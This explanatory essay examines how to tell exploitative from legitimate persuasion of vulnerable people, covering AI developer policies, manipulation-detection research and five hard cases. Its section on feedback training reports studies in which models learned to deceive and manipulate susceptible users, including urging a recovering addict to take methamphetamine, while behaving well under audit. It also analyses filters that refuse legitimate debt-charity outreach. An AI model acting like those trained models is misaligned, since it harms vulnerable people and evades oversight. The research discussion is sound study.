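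When a request comes from an automated system and nobody is there to answer questions, the model could leave a marked gap for the total cost and add a line about free debt advice. The charity could easily fill the gap with the word "free".

### Anthropic's usage policy

Language model developers have written rules that bear on the two requests. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who uses its Claude models, including businesses that build products on them, and forbids "deceptive or abusive practices that exploit individuals", including on the basis of age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". These categories match those in the EU's AI Act almost word for word. Anthropic gives predatory lending and abusive debt collection as examples of such practices.

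A separate rule forbids products that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by "impairing decision-making". Other rules forbid impersonating organisations and making websites that mimic legitimate ones. These would cover many lookalike debt advertisements.

Anthropic's rules draw on all three criteria. The ban on predatory lending mainly protects people's interests, the ban on impairing decisions fits the weakness view, and the bans on impersonation and imitation concern honesty. Unlike the AI Act, the two main rules can be broken without significant harm. A company that used Claude to run the European Commission's subliminal quit-smoking chatbot might therefore break Anthropic's rules if the hidden words impaired smokers' decisions, even though the AI Act does not ban the chatbot.

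Anthropic does not exclude any industry as such, so a lender may use Claude to write to people in debt. This is sensible because a credit union and a predatory lender may send similar requests. But the rule does not set a price at which a loan becomes predatory. To decide whether £920 in interest is too much, a model or a human reviewer would need something like Wertheimer's idea of a fair price, which has its own difficulties.

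Anthropic has stricter requirements for what it calls high-risk uses, and they may affect the charity more than the lender. If the charity uses Claude to advise a woman on how to respond to a court claim, a qualified person must review the advice before she gets it, and the charity must tell her that it used AI. The lender would need a similar review if it used Claude to approve her loan, but the requirement on credit does not mention advertising loans. Legal advice should be checked because a mistake could harm her seriously. Even so, the text message offering her the loan may receive less scrutiny than the advice that could help her avoid it.

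The usage policy governs what people do with Claude. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude itself, and acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to them. Anthropic also monitors how people use its models and can limit or suspend an account. Monitoring may reveal what a single request does not, such as a firm asking for debt advice messages under six different names.

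### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sets out how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. It published a new version on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't cover. The new version is based on five values: models should be faithful to what people intend, minimise harm, be honest and open, support people's agency and act with care.

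According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm includes taking account of an action's foreseeable consequences, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people it affects. Both values fit the interests view and give a model reason to consider what happens to the borrower. Facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which is close to accommodating reduced capacity.

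It is less clear whose agency OpenAI has in mind. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, describes a new principle of helping *users* understand and decide for themselves. In the second debt request, the user is the lender and the borrower is only someone the message will affect, so the Spec seems to protect her interests more clearly than her judgement. The value of honesty has a similar limit. Newsroom America summarises it as covering what the model itself knows, does and is unsure of, but it is the lender who left out the £1,920.

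The borrower has some protection against manipulation. In the previous version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) listed "red lines" that apply to every use of its models. One prohibits using the models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or to undermine human autonomy. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the red lines have not changed.

OpenAI does not want its models to replace a user's judgement with their own. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, it gives the example of a user who might regret sending an angry email. The model can "surface these considerations and help the user reflect", but should not treat its guess about what the user will eventually decide as the user's decision. This approach works well when the user bears most of the consequences, but a lender who is warned that his letter hides the total cost may send it anyway, leaving the borrower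 no better off.

Mowshowitz criticises many of the Spec's new examples because their answers are obvious, so a model does not learn from them what to do in difficult cases. A loan shark asking for help to threaten a widow would be one such example. The lender with the £1,920 loan would be more instructive, because he is asking for something a credit union could properly ask for too.

In the 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI told models never to ask users about their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. In OpenAI's example, a model asked for the volume of a spherical bomb should calculate it without asking whether the person plans to build one. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 version calls for clarification as needed. A question about the total cost should be acceptable even under the 2025 wording, because the model needs the answer to write a good message.

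In 2025 OpenAI also said it deals with scams and spam mainly through its wider systems, because such abuses depend on how people use a text after the model writes it. However carefully a model read the debt requests, for example, it could not tell that the user would put the charity-like message above a real charity's search result.

A rule does not ensure that models follow it. Cornelißen points out that OpenAI says its working models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models against their developers' published rules. The researchers' software split the rules into individual statements and generated prompts to test each one, and models judged the answers. The researchers found compliance gaps of up to 20%. The audit is older than the current Spec, and the judges included the developers' own models, which may share the blind spots of the models they judged.

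### How well models and people detect manipulation

Researchers have created many datasets for testing whether software can recognise manipulation, but few contain anything like the debt requests. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 earlier datasets and studies, including one that uses film dialogue, one that uses reality television and one that uses courtroom transcripts. According to the paper, none of the 14 fully accounts for whether the persuader's aim was good or bad, and only two partly do. Since the two debt requests share a style but differ in aim, a detector could do well on most of these datasets and still confuse the charity with the lender.

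One of the two partial exceptions is PersuSafety, which Liu and colleagues built in 2025 to test whether models refuse unethical persuasion tasks and whether they use unethical tactics in simulated conversations. They showed that people can steer models into using such tactics over several turns. These results are evidence about one error, writing exploitative text. The refusal rate on unethical tasks can't measure the other error, refusing legitimate outreach, because a model that refused every request about debt would get a perfect score.

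Shen and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows a deeper problem with detection. They recruited 1,035 people in the United States and Britain, each of whom chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after discussing the question with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. For some, the model had a harmful hidden aim, such as promoting risky investments. For others, the hidden aim was to benefit them, and another group talked to a model with no hidden aim.

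The researchers then applied four existing methods of detecting manipulation or persuasion to these conversations, but the results did not correlate with how much people's beliefs had changed. A filter based on these methods could therefore flag a flattering conversation that changed nobody's mind and miss a plain one that changed someone's beliefs a lot. Models that predicted the change directly did better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5. But even a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation between people, and some models consistently overestimated or underestimated the change.

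An exploitative sender may not need to request suspicious tactics either. Shen and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which models with hidden aims moved people towards harmful financial and emotional choices. Models given only a hidden aim were nearly as effective as those also given explicit psychological strategies. Similarly, the lender can ask for "a warm message that gets people to call" and let the model choose the tactics.

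People often sense pressure without being able to identify it. Before their main experiment on disclosure notices, Smith and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had tried an early version. One said that the model seemed to be pushing, "but I didn't know how", and that labels beneath its messages made the tactics clearer. Others had spotted the manipulation unaided because the early model was so obvious. The researchers made the model subtler for the main experiment, where participants who saw no notices considered its advice less biased than participants who saw them did. Readers may therefore notice a clumsy exploitative message, but they probably cannot be relied on to notice a skilful one.

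These experiments concern models that influence the person they are talking to. A debtor who receives a text message can't question the model that wrote it and probably doesn't know a model was involved, so the results may not carry over to messages a model writes for someone else to send.

None of these detection studies distinguishes messages that accommodate reduced capacity from messages that rely on it. Shen and colleagues treat vulnerability as something that can make influence worse, but vulnerability alone doesn't distinguish a message that helps a confused reader from one that profits from her confusion, since both address a vulnerable person. A direct test could use pairs of letters, such as the benefits office's and the lender's. Researchers would first send clearer versions to some readers to find out which letter gets fewer responses when people understand it better. They could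 then check whether a model can identify that letter from the text alone, and whether it does better after asking one question.

### When feedback teaches a model to find susceptible people

A model can also learn to exploit people without being asked to. In 2024, Marcus Williams and colleagues trained language models by rewarding answers that simulated users liked. The models learned to manipulate and deceive some users to get better ratings. One told a simulated recovering addict to take a small amount of methamphetamine to get through the week.

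Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. That makes the problem hard to find. An auditor who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would see only two susceptible users on average, and would have about a 13% chance of seeing none. Adding safety training, or using another model to filter out bad answers, helped in some cases but made the manipulation subtler in others.

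The users were simulated, and the models were small by today's standards, so the study does not show that current products single out real people. Later work supports parts of the worry. *Machine Bullshit* linked training on human feedback to more misleading use of true statements, and Smith and colleagues cite studies in which models told only to be persuasive used flattery, emotional appeals and false authority. The experiments by Shen and by Smith show that a model given a hidden aim by researchers can shift real people's beliefs, but they do not show a model learning from feedback which real people to target.

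Senders can recreate the conditions that produced this finding. A lender might let a model write thousands of different text messages and reward it for each signed loan. If people who have just lost a job respond best to messages about shame, the model could learn to send them those messages, although nobody at the lender chose to target them. A debt charity could have a milder version of this problem if it rewarded its model for every call. The charity would do better to reward the model for callers who later say they understood their options, and to check the results separately for the people most likely to be confused.

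### The cost of missed exploitation and mistaken refusals

Even a fairly accurate filter can make many mistakes if exploitative requests are rare. Suppose that 200 of every 10,000 requests for persuasive messages are exploitative, and that a filter catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the other requests. These figures, and all those below, are invented.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
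|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitative requests | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Legitimate requests | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| All requests | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Of the requests the filter flags, 27% are exploitative. If the model refuses them all, it refuses nearly three legitimate requests for each exploitative one.

Whether the filter is worthwhile depends on what the blocked messages would have done. Suppose each exploitative message would lead 20 readers to take a loan that leaves each of them £800 worse off, a total loss of £16,000. Blocking 180 such messages saves readers £2.88 million. If each legitimate message would have brought its readers £5,000 in benefits or cheaper debts, blocking 490 of them loses readers £2.45 million. The filter then does some good overall, but it would do more harm than good if each legitimate message were worth more than about £5,900.

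The error rate for some senders may also be much higher than the 5% average. Requests from debt charities and quitlines mention shame, addiction and missed payments, so they look more like exploitative requests than requests for garden chair advertisements do. Suppose 500 of the 9,800 legitimate requests come from such organisations, and the filter flags 60% of them. They would account for 300 of the 490 mistakes, while only about 2% of other legitimate requests would be wrongly flagged. The filter could then do the most harm to the vulnerable people it is meant to protect.

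A model could reduce this damage by asking its question about cost and income whenever the filter flags a request, and refusing only if the answer is bad or missing. If 90% of the 490 legitimate senders answered satisfactorily, and 30% of the 180 exploitative ones lied well enough to get through, the model would refuse 126 exploitative requests and 49 legitimate ones. It would stop fewer exploitative messages than before, but its net benefit would rise from £430,000 to about £1.77 million.

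## Cases in which the criteria give opposite answers

We can identify many exploitative messages by asking what a loan costs and who profits. A lender who hides £920 in interest, for example, fails all three criteria. Other senders could answer such questions honestly and still leave us unsure whether their messages are exploitative. In the five cases below, a message can look acceptable on one criterion and wrong on another.

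### Comforting untruths in dementia care

A woman with dementia asks where her mother is, though her mother died forty years ago. If a carer tells her that her mother is dead, she may grieve as if for the first time, then forget and ask again, possibly several times a day.

Many carers choose an untruth instead. *Fake bus stops for persons with dementia?* cites earlier work in which more than 90% of carers occasionally lied to the people they looked after. For *An ethnographic study to develop a taxonomy of lies* (Murray, Thompson and colleagues, 2024), the lead researcher worked as a nurse on two hospital wards in north-east England and recorded 250 untruths by 63 members of staff in 338 hours. The study counted anything short of the whole truth, including jokes that deceived nobody.

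When one patient called for her "mam", a healthcare assistant said her mam was at home and fine, and the patient stopped asking. When another patient refused her painkillers, an irritated nurse said the patient's daughter had rung to say she must take them. The patient let the nurse put them in her mouth but later spat them out. Murray and colleagues conclude that untruths helped when staff were kind and wanted to meet the patient's needs, and were much less likely to help when staff wanted to finish a task. But their evidence rests largely on one observer's judgement of motives and reactions, and they did not compare untruths with equally kind truthful answers.

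The answer about the patient's mother is acceptable on the interests criterion because it spared the patient distress. It fails the honesty criterion because it was false and the patient believed it. It also seems to fail the weakness criterion, since it worked only because she had forgotten her mother's death. The restored-capacity test helps little because she would not have asked if her memory were restored, so we are left judging by her interests.

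The best defence of the untruth is that the truth would not help her. Accurate information usually helps people plan or come to terms with a loss, but she would forget it within the hour. The best objection is that carers who get used to lying may stop looking for honest ways to comfort people. The assistant could instead have said, "You're missing your mam. What was she like?" Murray and colleagues found that staff often lied automatically, with no real purpose. One pharmacist promised to return to a patient in two minutes, then left the ward. *Transitions to Long-Term Care for People Living with Dementia* adds that well-meant deception can reinforce the idea that people with dementia cannot handle the truth.

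Casey, Lynch and colleagues (2020), in *To Lie or Not to Lie*, put the question to 14 people with memory problems and 18 carers. Both groups rejected deliberate deception but accepted a "good lie" from a carer who knew the person and wanted to ease their distress. People who can take part in a focus group may not speak for those with severe dementia, but their views are some guide to what people would agree to in advance. The case for the untruth would be much stronger if the woman had once told her family not to keep reminding her of her mother's death, and weaker if she had always insisted on hearing the truth.

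Untruths about medicine are harder to defend than letting a woman wrongly believe that her mother is at home, because they can take away a choice. *Care That Matters*, a study of care homes, describes a member of staff mixing medicine into residents' yogurt without telling them. Those residents may have wanted to refuse it. The patient with the painkillers had actually said no. There may be good reasons to overrule her, but staff should then treat it as overruling a refusal, not as a white lie.

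### Charity appeals to lonely older people

Suppose a charity writes every two months to an 84-year-old widower who gets little other post. The charity thanks him warmly and explains accurately what £15 will buy for a sick child. He sends £15 each time, partly because he cares about the children and partly because he likes getting the letters.

The letters are honest. The interests criterion is hard to apply because a donation is not mainly meant to benefit the donor. If we count only his money, every appeal fails. If we add the children's gains to his losses, the charity could justify pressing him for far more than he can spare. It seems better to ask whether giving serves something he cares about and leaves him enough to live on, and £90 a year probably does. The result on the weakness criterion depends on whether he would still give if he had company. If he gives mainly to keep the letters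 coming, the charity is relying on his loneliness, even if all the money reaches the children.

The best-known British case about older donors is that of Olive Cooke, a 92-year-old from Bristol who had sold poppies for the Royal British Legion for 76 years when she died in May 2015. According to UK Fundraising's *FRSB publishes interim report into fundraising practices following Olive Cooke allegations*, two national newspapers linked her death to charity letters and calls before the coroner had reported. The Independent reports that the coroner ruled that she had taken her own life, that she had depression and breast cancer, and that her family said the letters were not to blame. Decision Marketing's *Charities cleared over Olive's suicide* says that the coroner rejected the link, but The Independent attributes that view only to the family. None of these accounts says that the coroner found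 charities had caused her death.

The letters did upset her, though. The Fundraising Standards Board, which then oversaw charity fundraising, investigated how she came to receive so many. Her family said in its report, *FRSB Investigation into Charity Fundraising Practices instigated by Mrs Olive Cooke's case* (2016), that the number of charities writing to her had left her distressed and overwhelmed. Of the 1,442 charities that replied to the Board, 99 had her details, and she had given to at least 88 of them. Their letters to her rose from 119 in 2000 to 466 in 2014, and the Board thought this was only about a sixth of her charity post.

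On average, each charity sent her fewer than six letters a year, which seems reasonable. But 70 of the 99 had got her details from someone else. Another 24 had passed them on, nearly always on the grounds that she had not objected. Only 14 included an opt-out tick box in everything they sent. The Board accepted that no single charity could have known the total. So every letter could have met all three criteria while the letters together put her under pressure to give. The Board's findings are evidence about volume and consent. It did not ask whether she was lonely or gave for that reason.

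The Institute of Fundraising then tightened the charities' code, which it had written. Every addressed appeal had to explain how to stop receiving more, callers had to hang up when asked, and charities could no longer sell supporters' data. The code had allowed "reasonable persuasion", but the new wording banned unreasonably intrusive behaviour that puts undue pressure on people to give. The Fundraising Regulator has since taken over the code, which also has a section on people in vulnerable circumstances, and offers a Fundraising Preference Service for people who want to stop appeals.

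These reforms mainly help people who know they want fewer letters. Only five of the 99 charities said Mrs Cooke had asked them to remove her from their lists, and the widower would not ask because he enjoys the post. The charity could send him some letters that do not ask for money. If he kept giving, the charity would have more reason to think he cared about the children.

A charity could fairly argue that generous people are still generous after their husbands or wives die. If it stopped writing to widowed donors, it would be treating their kindness as a symptom of grief. But a charity that keeps writing to whoever responds best may end up with a list of people who find it hard to say no, and a good cause does not entitle it to profit from that.

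### Payments for getting vaccinated

During the COVID-19 pandemic, some governments offered people money to get vaccinated. Critics worried that poor people would find the money hard to refuse, or would take it as a sign that the vaccine was dangerous.

*Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations* (Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomized trial of such a payment with 8,286 Swedish adults under 50. An offer of 200 kronor, about $24, raised the vaccination rate within 30 days by 4.2 percentage points, from 71.6%. The effect was similar for people on high and low incomes. *Financial incentives for COVID-19 vaccines in a rural low-resource setting* reports a trial with 6,963 people in Ghana. Cash raised the vaccination rate by 6.3 percentage points among those whose vaccination status the researchers could verify, and an offer of 20 cedis worked better than one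 of 60.

Paying people to get vaccinated does not always work. In *Financial Incentives for COVID-19 Vaccination*, Ternovski, Jilke and colleagues (2025) tested an offer of up to €40 in a study of 41,548 adults in the German city of Ravensburg. The offer made no clear difference to the people who received it. Others living at the same addresses were slightly less likely to get a booster at the advertised events (1.0% compared with 1.3%), though they may only have put it off because the first events had long queues. Ternovski and colleagues also cite two reviews of earlier studies that found small gains overall.

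These results count somewhat against the idea that cash overwhelms poor people's judgement. If it did, we might expect the Swedish payment to have had the largest effect on poor people, and the larger Ghanaian payment to have worked better than the smaller one. *Use of financial incentives to increase adult vaccination coverage* reports that payments had more effect on undecided people than on those who refused vaccination, so the money may mostly prompt undecided people to act. But four of the six COVID-19 studies it found were based only on hypothetical offers.

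A payment for getting vaccinated passes the interests criterion if the vaccine is likely to do the person more good than harm, and passes the honesty criterion if the sender is open about side effects. The weakness criterion rules it out only if poverty counts as a weakness. If only reduced capacity counts, the payment passes this criterion too when, for example, a woman needs the $24 but understands what the vaccine does and uses good judgement in accepting.

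Lotteries are harder to justify on this criterion. Suppose a state offers one prize of $1 million and four million people enter, so each entry is worth 25 cents on average. If the lottery persuades far more people than a payment of 25 cents would, some may be overestimating their chances, although others may enjoy a gamble. None of the three trials tested a lottery, so they cannot settle this. The review of adult vaccination cites work on flu vaccines for health workers, in which incentives that included gifts and raffles made no significant difference, but health workers are not typical of the hesitant public.

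The strongest argument against paying is that the same $24 is pocket money to a surgeon and a week's bus fares to a cleaner, so only the cleaner is under pressure. The strongest reply is that withholding the money would not make the cleaner any freer. She would have $24 less and might also go without the vaccine. The reply is weaker if the payment is large. For $5,000, someone might hide a past allergic reaction from the doctor, and the offer could then harm the person it was meant to protect. In Ravensburg, everyone had to consult a doctor and sign a consent form before the injection, which gave them independent advice and a chance to change their minds.

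### Expensive funerals for the newly bereaved

Suppose a funeral director gives a widow an accurate price list and tells her that the funeral she wants will cost £3,900. A firm across town would provide much the same for £2,700, but she does not ring it.

Few people in her position do. *Funerals Market Investigation* (2020), the result of a nearly two-year inquiry by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), describes customers who follow a recommendation or return to the firm their family used before, and who take little notice of price. It estimates that customers across much of the market overpaid by an average of at least £400 per funeral from 2014 to 2018. The National Association of Funeral Directors (NAFD) disputes the calculation, and its *CMA publishes final report January 2021* (2021) points to surveys in which most bereaved people were satisfied with the service and the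 cost. But satisfaction doesn't show that customers didn't overpay, because a widow who never saw the £2,700 price has no reason to be dissatisfied with £3,900.

People in the funeral trade disagree about how far grief impairs judgement. In its full report, the CMA (2020) quotes a customer who forgot how to start a car just after their father died in their arms. The researcher Kate Woodthorpe told the CMA that families often choose their clearest-thinking member to deal with the funeral director, and that this may not be the person grieving most. The CMA concluded that most customers cannot engage effectively with the purchase, partly because even calm ones are short of time and experience.

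The director's offer is honest. It passes the effect version of the interests criterion, because the widow needs a funeral and this is a good one. It may fail the division version, because she pays £1,200 more than she needs to. Whether it passes the weakness criterion depends on why she did not ring the other firm. She might have chosen the first firm even if she had had the energy to compare prices, because it buried her parents. But if she didn't compare prices because she was too tired, the sale relied on her exhaustion.

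In the director's defence, shops do not usually have to recommend cheaper rivals, and she may believe that her service is worth the difference. The CMA did not question individual directors' motives. But grieving customers seldom compare prices, so prices can drift upwards across the trade even if nobody plans it. The argument against the director is much stronger if she has noticed this and sets her prices accordingly. The CMA's *Funeral directors sales practices and transparency* also found that some directors did not mention prices until late in the meeting, though the CMA could not tell how often directors steered customers towards more expensive options.

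Since 2021, funeral directors have had to show customers a standard price list. This makes comparison easier, but the CMA's *Funerals sector Annual review of market outcomes* (2025) found no evidence that people were shopping around much more. At larger firms, average revenue per funeral rose more slowly than inflation between 2021 and 2024, but the CMA could not show that the price lists were the reason. The CMA decided against price controls, partly because firms might respond by cutting quality, which no independent body regulates outside Scotland.

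A friend who comes to the meeting may not help much either. In the CMA's survey, 77% of people arranging a funeral went with someone else directly affected by the death. Some people also find it hard to talk about money in front of relatives. A friend who was not close to the dead man could ring three firms before the meeting, so that the widow would not have to look mean in front of anyone. The funeral cannot wait for months, but the headstone can, so a considerate director would not mention the headstone in the first week.

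### Scam warnings that sound like scams

A bank could send its customers this text:

> URGENT from your bank: criminals are trying to empty your account. Act NOW. Call 0800 555 0199.

A scammer could send the same message. Scammers often create fear and urgency, and many pose as officials. The ABA Banking Journal reports a study in which researchers contacted older people in the name of an invented government agency. More than 30% engaged with it in some way.

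The bank's best excuse for copying these techniques is that mild warnings may do nothing. *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* (Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda, 2024) examined a calm message that a Danish bank sent in 2020, mostly to customers over 40, warning of criminals who phone pretending to be from the bank or the police. The study compared 247 fraud victims with 1,200 other customers from before and after the warning, and found no significant effect. One of the bank's fraud experts thought there was "something weird" about a bank telling people not to trust callers from banks.

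Frightening warnings may not be more effective. The Scams Against Older Adults Advisory Group's *A Review of Scam Prevention Messaging Research* (2024) describes an experiment in which people learned to picture a man in a black ski mask whenever a telemarketer called. This technique did not stop them from engaging with a fraudulent offer later. People also follow warnings less well under stress, and scammers coach their victims to ignore warnings. Some people who paid scammers in gift cards had seen signs in the shop warning about scams.

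Calm warnings can work if they are more personal than a mass message. In an experiment that Jensen and colleagues summarise, volunteers telephoned 895 past fraud victims. Those who heard a warning were less likely to fall for a mock scam two or four weeks later. The Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers* also describes the experiment. A bank that can afford such calls therefore has less excuse for frightening people.

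The bank's urgent text is acceptable on the interests criterion if it prevents more harm than it causes. But it may teach customers to ring whatever number arrives in an alarming message, which would help the next scammer. It is questionable on the weakness criterion if it works only because people panic. It is acceptable on the honesty criterion only if the bank has evidence that someone is attacking that customer's account.

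Honesty can make a warning less effective. The Advisory Group cites an experiment on a real payment service in which people were less likely to ignore warnings that seemed to be about their own transaction, such as one calling it "highly likely to be deceptive". Suppose a bank's software flags 1,000 payments, of which 50 are scams. The bank could truthfully tell all 1,000 customers that one in twenty payments like theirs is a scam, but fewer people might stop than if it falsely told them all that their payment was highly likely to be a scam.

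Using urgency to make people pause is easier to defend than using it to make them act. "Don't pay yet. Ring the number on the back of your card" is firm, but it gives the customer time to think and a phone number that a scammer cannot choose. If the warning is mistaken, she usually loses only a few minutes. KFF Health News describes a bank teller who became suspicious when a customer asked for a large sum in cash. The branch manager, who had known the customer for years, used her authority to slow the customer down by taking her into an office to talk, and the scam ended there.

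### Which facts would change the verdicts

| Case | Interests | Weakness | Honesty | Facts that would change a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling a woman with dementia that her dead mother is at home | Acceptable if it spares her distress | Wrong at first sight, but the test breaks down | Wrong | She once asked always to hear the truth, or a truthful answer would calm her as well |
| Accurate appeals to a lonely widower | Acceptable if he cares about the cause and can afford it | Wrong if he gives for company | Acceptable | He stops giving once he has company, or dozens of other charities write to him too |
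| Payment for vaccination | Acceptable if the vaccine is likely to help | Acceptable for modest cash, doubtful for a lottery | Acceptable if open about side effects | The sum is large enough to make people hide medical risks |
| An accurate offer of an expensive funeral | Acceptable compared with no funeral, doubtful on price | Wrong if exhaustion stopped her from comparing | Acceptable | No cheaper firm offers the same, or a calmer friend has compared prices for her |
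| An urgent scam warning | Acceptable if it prevents more harm than it causes | Doubtful if it works through panic | Acceptable only if the danger is real | The bank has checked this account, or a calm call would work as well |

The panic button and the healthy-food campaign for children are easier to judge than these five cases. The subliminal quit-smoking chatbot is more like the dementia case, except that smokers could have consented first.

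Prior consent, time to reconsider, a cheaper alternative and independent advice address different concerns. A cheaper alternative bears on the widow's interests, because it shows how much she is overpaying. Time to reconsider and independent advice bear on weakness, because they help people recover some of the judgement they have lost to grief or panic. They do little for the woman with dementia, who will have forgotten the question by the time anyone has advised her. Of the four, only consent goes far towards excusing a falsehood, and it has to be real. Mrs Cooke's failure to tick a box gave the charities almost no evidence of what she wanted.

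### Disagreements that more facts would not settle

Suppose we knew that the woman with dementia would never discover the lie, that it always calmed her, and that no truthful answer did. Someone who judges actions by their consequences would approve of the lie. Kant would not, because he thought lying was always wrong. Neither is mistaken about dementia, so another study of dementia wards would not resolve their disagreement.

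If the widower gives only because he is lonely, but the letters make him happy and his £90 a year cures a child, Brenkert would still say that the charity treated him unfairly. A defender of the interests view could reply that nobody might be worse off. The charity could avoid the choice by befriending him without asking for money, but it would then have less to spend on children.

People could agree about every effect of vaccination payments and still disagree about whether an offer is fair when only poor people find it hard to refuse. In the funeral case, they could agree about the widow's state of mind and still disagree about how much profit is too much. Scam warnings leave the least room for disagreement because nearly everyone wants the customer to keep her money. Most of the dispute is about which warnings work, and banks could test that.
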